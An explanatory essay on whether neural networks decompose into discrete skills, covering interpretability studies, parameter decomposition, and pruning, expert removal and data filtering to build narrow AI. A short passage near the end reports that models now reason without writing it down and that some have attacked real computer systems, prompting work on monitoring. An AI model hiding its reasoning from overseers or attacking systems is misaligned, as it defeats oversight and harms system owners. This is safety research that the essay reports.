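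A second Goodfire article reports that switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) finds the work convincing in many respects but points out that interpretability is supposed to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The quantization model supports this concern, since many rare skills contribute very little to average loss. Even if each neuron can be understood on its own, a skill may involve many of them.

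### How Claude breaks lines

The line-break skill found among the gradient clusters is one of the best-understood skills in a large model. Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). In text with a fixed line width, the model has to determine whether the next word fits on the line. This depends on the number of characters already on the line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word. The model receives text as tokens, so the input doesn't give these lengths directly.

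The researchers found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve in a space of about six dimensions. A dictionary of features divides this curve into overlapping stretches, with one feature active at low counts, another at somewhat higher ones, and so on. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens, use these curves to estimate the space left on a line. They rotate the curve for the current count against the curve for the line width so that the two match when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate than any one alone. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so that a simple boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

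This is good evidence that a network can be decomposed, because the parts have clear functions and fit together into an algorithm that people can follow. It is weaker evidence that a network's skills form a list. The gradient method treats this skill as one item, but the skill involves counting, remembering a width, comparing two quantities and anticipating a word, and some of these could serve other purposes. An autoencoder breaks the counting step alone into several features, and a larger dictionary could divide the same curve more finely. Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath warned in 2025 that autoencoders might use much of their capacity on common curves like this one instead of on rarer features. Counting characters may also be a matter of degree. A small model might count to within ten characters and a larger one to within two, with no threshold between them.

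### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's parameters instead of its activations. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It aims for components that add up to the original parameters, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible needed for any one input. Several components can be active on the same token, so the method does not need tokens to be monogenic.

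In the original version, each component took as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each parameter matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied this method to a toy model with an induction head and recovered the expected two-step circuit. It also found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2-small, an early language model.

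Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have since decomposed a complete language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each matrix W as

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + Δ,

where each subcomponent u vᵀ responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes along one direction in its output, u. The remainder Δ should be small. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token. During training, the method weakens the supposedly unimportant subcomponents by varying amounts and penalises any change in the model's output. Some of these combinations are random, and an optimizer chooses others to do as much damage as possible.

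This test discourages the method from splitting one real mechanism into several near-copies. If the method used ten copies, each marked as important for a different context, random weakening would leave several of the other nine partly switched on for any given token, and their combined output would be too large. If the subcomponents are real parts of the network, the number in use should not depend on how many are available. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by varying the number available eightfold, and the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000. For transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders, the number in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

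In the main decomposition, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use across the model, which needed an average of 205 of them per token. Many had recognisable roles. One responds to forms of the verb "to be" and interacts with another that responds to "it". Another pair works through several attention heads to direct attention to the most recent tokens, and each member of the pair is important on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited parameters by hand to change the model's predictions about emotions in a predictable way.

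These numbers don't fit the simple version of the quantization model, in which tokens are monogenic. If tokens are polygenic, the use frequencies add up to the average number of quanta per token instead of to one, and they could still follow a power law. But the 205 subcomponents can't be counted as 205 quanta, because each belongs to a single matrix and even a simple skill needs several. Some subcomponents also appeared to take part in two unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents into larger components but rarely used it.

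The decomposition also leaves a lot unexplained. The original model has a loss of 2.71, which rises to 2.84 when the method randomly weakens the unimportant subcomponents. The original model had already reached 2.84 after 27 per cent of its training. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the loss matches the original model's after 8 to 12 per cent of training, depending on the cut-off for importance. Under the quantization model, with α = 0.083, a network has about 30 per cent of its final quanta after 27 per cent of its training. A 5 per cent rise in loss could therefore mean that most of the model's skills are missing from the explanation, or that the decomposition does everything slightly worse, and we can't tell which from the average loss.

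The stable count is similarly limited because it includes only subcomponents active at least once in a million tokens. Under the quantization model, there should be a long tail of rarer skills, each with little effect on the loss that guides the method. To test the theory properly, researchers could decompose models of several sizes from one family and check whether the larger models contain the smaller ones' components plus rarer ones.

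### A network rebuilt from quanta

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) tried to extract quanta from a network and run them in its place, which the 2023 paper had only suggested. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 examples of turning digits into words, such as "346" into "three hundred forty six". They calculated how much the network's update in each stretch of training should have improved each word prediction. They then looked for sets of predictions that had improved at the same times. Each set, with its timing, became a candidate quantum, and a prediction could belong to several sets.

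This gave 13 candidate quanta. Minniti and colleagues used them to build a second network, in which each quantum switches on only for certain inputs and can pass its result to later quanta. The second network had 36 per cent of the original's parameters and chose the same next word as the original 84.7 per cent of the time. Of the 39 small units that produce its output, 23 matched a simple description reasonably well, such as the position of a word or the word before it.

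That is the closest anyone has come to the original promise, but it is still far from reading a language model as code. The extracted model differed from its source on about one prediction in seven, even though the task was naming numbers, which a short program can do perfectly. The method also requires each prediction either to use a quantum or not, so the sharp division into units comes partly from the method itself. Minniti and colleagues have not tried it on natural language, and they note that the recovered units may differ between training runs.

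They had more success building a network from known skills. They wrote a Python program for number naming, divided it into 20 quanta and trained a network with that structure. It got 97.8 per cent of the sequences right, compared with 84.2 per cent for a transformer of about the same size. When they used its internal signals as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer, that model's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent. So a list of skills can be very useful for training a network, but for most of what a language model does, nobody has such a program to start from.

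Another of their experiments raises a problem for universality. In an artificial task, a network had to learn to give both final answers and the intermediate results they depended on. It learned the intermediate results first when questions about the final answers were only slightly more common, but when those questions were five times as common, it usually learned the final answers first, apparently by computing them directly. Two networks with the same abilities may therefore contain different quanta because their training data had different proportions of questions, and a catalogue of one network's quanta would then be partly wrong for the other.

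### What scale does to the list

Even if the quantization model is correct, researchers may not be able to list all of a network's skills. Michaud argues in the 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis that the theory describes the worst case for complete interpretability. Each increase in scale adds modules that the network uses more rarely than any it had before. To find them, researchers need a tool with room for more modules, and they need more text in which those modules are active. With α = 0.083, doubling the number of quanta cuts the frequency of the rarest by slightly more than half. The tool then needs twice the capacity and about 2.1 times the text, so the compute needed to train it rises roughly fourfold. A skill used on one token in a billion would come up 10,000 times in a training set of ten trillion tokens, but only about once in a sample of a billion tokens that a researcher might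 examine.

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues allowed for two alternatives to the quanta account of scale. The first is that what networks learn does not divide into discrete parts. A larger network might then do much the same things as a smaller one but more precisely, for instance by keeping a finer count of characters. An explanation of the small network would explain much of the large one, and the number of parts would not have to grow without limit. The second is that scale completely changes what a network learns. Researchers would then need a new explanation for each larger model. It might be shorter, for instance if a general method of addition replaced thousands of memorized sums, but it might also be harder to understand. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, which counts against a complete change but fits both the quanta account and the first alternative.

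An incomplete list of a network's parts is likely to lack those that rarely operate, so the worst case matters most for rare and dangerous behaviour. Two leading laboratories no longer make a complete account their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that they do not put into words and investigating why incidents happened.

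Lindsey attributes the change to the needs of current safety work. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some have attacked real computer systems. A monitor can catch some of this behaviour without a full inventory of the model's skills, so the change in priorities is only weak evidence about whether such an inventory is possible.

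## Can a narrow AI be built from only the skills it needs?

To build a narrow AI, a developer would need only a way to get the wanted skills without the rest, not a complete list of a network's skills. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) give several reasons to want such systems. A coding assistant based on a general model also stores knowledge of Roman history and home cooking, which takes up memory without helping its users. A system with fewer skills may lack dangerous ones, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, and may be easier to understand and verify. Operating independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so people might find a collection of narrow tools easier to control than one general agent.

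Narrow AI would be easy to build if quanta were independent and separable. If they were independent, a network could learn the skills of one domain from that domain's data alone. If they were separable, each skill would occupy its own part of the network, so a developer could delete the others. If every quantum also took up the same amount of space, a job that needs one in fifty of a model's quanta would need a network one fiftieth the size. Michaud and colleagues tested both properties, first on toy networks and then on images and code.

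### Skills that depend on other skills

In the original multitask sparse parity task, knowing one subtask never helps with another. The 2025 paper extends it to compositional multitask sparse parity, in which some subtasks combine others. As before, control bits at the start of each input identify the subtask, and each subtask has its own fixed positions among the remaining bits, but now no two subtasks share a position. Several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is then the parity of the bits at all the positions belonging to those subtasks.

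Suppose subtask A uses positions 1, 4 and 8 of a nine-bit string, and subtask B uses positions 2, 5 and 9. In the string 101100011, A's positions hold three ones and B's hold one, so the answer to each subtask alone is "odd". With both control bits on, the network has to give the parity of all six positions, which is "even" because they hold four ones. A network that has already computed the answers to A and B can combine them to get this result without processing the string again, because the sum of two odd numbers is even.

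In the main experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of five tasks: four simple subtasks, each with four positions out of 64, and a composite that combined all four. Within two billion samples, 27 of the networks learned the composite, most of them in fewer than 200 million. Because the composite made up only a fifth of the mixture, these networks had seen at most 400 million examples of it. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite alone learned it within two billion samples.

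This is probably because knowing 15 of the 16 relevant bits gives no information about whether their total is odd or even. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Networks do not try the possibilities one by one, but parities do become much harder to learn as the number of positions grows. A network that has learned the four simple subtasks can compute their answers in its first layer, so the composite then requires only the parity of four values instead of 16 bits.

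Depth helped, as this explanation predicts. The 27 successes came from networks with two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite, and they took longer. Of 40 networks with a single layer widened to match the deeper networks' parameter count, 16 learned it. But the explanation can't be complete, because networks with one hidden layer have no later layer in which to combine the parts, yet they still did much better than those that saw only the composite.

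This result conflicts with the rule that networks learn skills in order of use frequency. No network learned the composite when it was the only task, with a frequency of 100 per cent, but most did when its frequency was 20 per cent. The number of examples a skill requires therefore depends on what the network has already learned, and a forecast based on a composite skill's own frequency will predict the skill too early if its parts are rare. This dependence is not universal, since the network that Minniti and colleagues trained sometimes learned final answers before intermediate results. Parity is an extreme case in which learning the final answer directly is practically impossible.

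Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car does not have to train on a broad range of text. The extra data in their experiment also covered only parts of the skill they wanted the model to learn, so the result is not evidence that a coding model needs Roman history. A developer who knew the component skills of programming could train on those and still get a narrow model. But nobody has a list of those components, so it may be safer to train on everything and cut the model down afterwards.

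### Cutting a skill out of a network

Cutting a model down by removing neurons or other parts is called pruning. To decide what to remove, Michaud and colleagues gave each neuron an ablation score, the absolute change in the average loss on the wanted task when that neuron alone is missing:

s = | L(without the neuron) − L(with the neuron) |.

They then removed neurons, starting with those that scored lowest. If skills were separable, this would leave only the neurons for the wanted task.

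The researchers tested this on networks that had learned two "skill trees", each made up of three simple subtasks and their composite. Nothing in one tree helps with the other. They wanted to keep the first composite and remove the second. Accuracy on the first fell quickly under pruning, so they retrained the network on that composite alone for 1,000 steps. This is too few steps to learn it from scratch, so any recovery means part of the mechanism had survived. The same amount of retraining could often restore the second composite too, at least in part, even after they had pruned as much as they could while keeping the first.

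The two trees were entangled, with some neurons having high ablation scores for both. This is an example of nonlocality, in which a skill is spread over neurons that also serve other skills. Ordinary training does not reward a network for keeping unrelated skills apart. The degree of entanglement depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks pruning for the first composite did remove the second permanently, but a developer could not know in advance whether a training run would produce such a network.

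Additional training can reduce the entanglement. Michaud and colleagues continued training on the first composite alone, with a penalty called group lasso added to the loss. For each neuron, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of its squared weights, then adds up the results over all neurons. Two weights of 1 add √2, or about 1.41, to the penalty if they are on the same neuron, and 2 if they are on different neurons. Training therefore favors concentrating the wanted skill in few neurons. Weights that serve only the other tree no longer reduce the loss, so the penalty shrinks them.

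After 10,000 steps of this, the researchers could prune the network much further, and retraining could not restore the second composite at any level of pruning. Nonlocality is therefore a default that training can change, at least in a network with eight subtasks.

### Digits and Python

The next test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the even digits as the narrow task. Michaud and colleagues started with a network that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and classified all ten digits with 98.7 per cent accuracy. They compared pruning this network with training a small one from scratch and with distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a larger one's output probabilities. Every method had to reach 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning needed fewer examples to produce a network of a given size, and it could produce smaller networks. The other methods could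 not reliably meet the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

For language, they used Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and chose predicting Python code as the narrow task. Testing every neuron separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the ablation scores from gradients. Even light pruning raised the loss quickly, but fairly brief retraining on Python brought it down again. Group lasso made the model easier to prune but raised the loss slightly, and pruning and retraining without it turned out to be more efficient. For a given model size and amount of Python text, this simpler method also gave a much lower loss than training from scratch or distilling from a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

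The comparison counts only the Python text used for retraining. A pruned model also benefits from Llama's original training, which the models built from scratch do not. Leaving out that training is fair for a developer who can download Llama for free, but the comparison does not show that a narrow model would need little training if no general model existed.

Random pruning worked about as well as targeted pruning. In one run, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the neurons and the lowest-scoring fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After about 5,400 steps of retraining, the loss on Python had returned to the original model's level of roughly 1.3. A model with the same amount removed at random started out worse but reached a loss of 1.301 by the same point.

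Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that they can find with their scores. Inaccurate scores may partly explain the result. The gradient estimates agreed fairly well with measured ablation scores for neurons (a correlation of 0.80 on a log scale) but hardly at all for channels (0.05). Much of the targeted channel pruning may therefore have been close to random. Retraining might also rebuild a skill that pruning has damaged, wherever in the model that skill was located.

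The bigger gap is that nobody tested the pruned models on anything except Python, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. The models may have lost their abilities in French and chemistry, or kept much of both. The experiment shows a way to make, with little compute, a small model that is good at Python, but it does not show that the model is narrow.

### Narrowing larger models

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) did measure the effects outside the chosen domain. The study used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Jha removed half of the 256 experts in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model, and kept those that contributed most on a sample of mostly code.

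The pruned model solved 89.6 per cent of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises, compared with 89.0 per cent for the original. On MBPP+, a similar but larger set, it lost 4.5 percentage points. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by 2 per cent on code and 131 per cent on general conversation. A model pruned by choosing experts at random solved 31 per cent of HumanEval+. This differs from the Llama result, perhaps because Jha did not retrain these models or because whole experts are more specialised than single neurons.

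A coding model can lose much of its general ability and keep most of its coding ability. But coding did not turn out to have its own separate set of experts, because it depends partly on experts that contribute equally to all kinds of text. Jha tried ranking experts by how much more they contribute to code than to general text, which should work well if coding skills have their own modules. This ranking discarded the shared experts, and the resulting model solved 20 per cent of HumanEval+. The best selection rule also differed between models. On Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the rule that had worked for Qwen lowered the score by 16.5 points, while a different rule lowered it by 3.7.

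The loss of general ability was also partly reversible. Removing three quarters of the experts raised perplexity on general conversation from 5.2 to 30.9. Less than three hours of retraining on one desktop machine lowered it to 9.4 without changing the remaining experts. About 30 per cent of the sample that supplied the retraining prompts was general conversation, so the recovery did not come from practising code alone, but anyone trying to restore the lost skills would use similar data.

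Storing all of Qwen's parameters at lower precision was a better way to save memory than pruning, unless memory was so short that the full model would have had to go below three bits per parameter. At roughly three bits each, the full model took up 17.1 gigabytes and scored 4.8 points higher on MBPP+ than a half-pruned model of 19.75 gigabytes.

Models may be easier to divide if developers train them for it. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters and made all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. The experts specialised in subjects such as health or politics, whereas those in an ordinary model trained on the same data specialised in categories such as prepositions and proper names. When each model kept only a quarter of its experts, chosen for one subject, its score on exam questions in that subject fell by about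 1 percentage point for the new model and about 10 for the ordinary one. With all its experts, the new model performed roughly as well as the ordinary one, though slightly worse on several tests.

The strongest evidence on removing unwanted skills comes from research that keeps them out during training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text, and the researchers either ignored the model's errors on those tokens or hid the tokens from the model. With the tokens hidden, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead raised that fraction to about one-thirtieth. The models trained with token filtering scored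 close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

Filtering requires a separate training run for every combination of permitted skills. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM that avoids this by adding small removable modules to each layer of the model. Training on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared core. Switching the module off then removes most of what the model learned specifically about virology. One run supported five combinations of skills with a fifth of the training compute that filtering would need, and the results were close to those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

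GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. With the modules off, the model predicted text from the removed domains as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training. For filtering the figure was 85 per cent, because the filter missed the unlabelled documents. The 60 per cent figure is high partly because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English. Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM at the scale of leading models or after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

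Such removal can also be hard to undo. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a related method to confine biology to removable parameters in a small model trained on Wikipedia. After they removed those parameters, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to an ordinary model's level. A model treated with a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after training, needed only 13 million.

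These results fit the idea that some skills are independent. A model can seemingly lack medical knowledge without much harm to its other abilities. But it is still a general model with a few subjects missing. In GRAM's main experiment, the core trained on 16 billion tokens, while the four removable domains had 160 million in total. Removing domains may be enough to keep virology from people who should not have it, but the model is no smaller and still has the breadth that makes autonomous action possible.

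Roland and colleagues also tested DEMix, an earlier design with a separate module for each domain and no shared core. It performed poorly when some domains had much less data than others, because each module had to learn basic language separately.

### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end their paper by asking where the generality of these models comes from. It may come from a large and varied collection of learned circuits, each for a particular task. If so, it should be possible in principle to move the relevant circuits into a small model that does its job as well as the general one. Nonlocality would make this difficult, but group lasso and removable modules suggest that better methods could overcome it.

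General ability may instead come from a single algorithm that the model applies to everything. A narrow system as strong in its subject as a general one would then have to contain the whole algorithm. It could lack facts about other subjects, but it might not be much smaller, and it could probably learn those subjects from new training data or even from a textbook in its prompt. The system would be narrow only in what it knows, so to keep it narrow, its developers would have to control what it can read as well as what they train it on.

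The experiments with mixture-of-experts models and GRAM suggest that a model has both specialised knowledge that developers can remove and a core that every domain uses. If so, how far developers can narrow a model depends on the job. Naming the right drug for a disease may rely mostly on removable knowledge, but finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program may rely mostly on the core.
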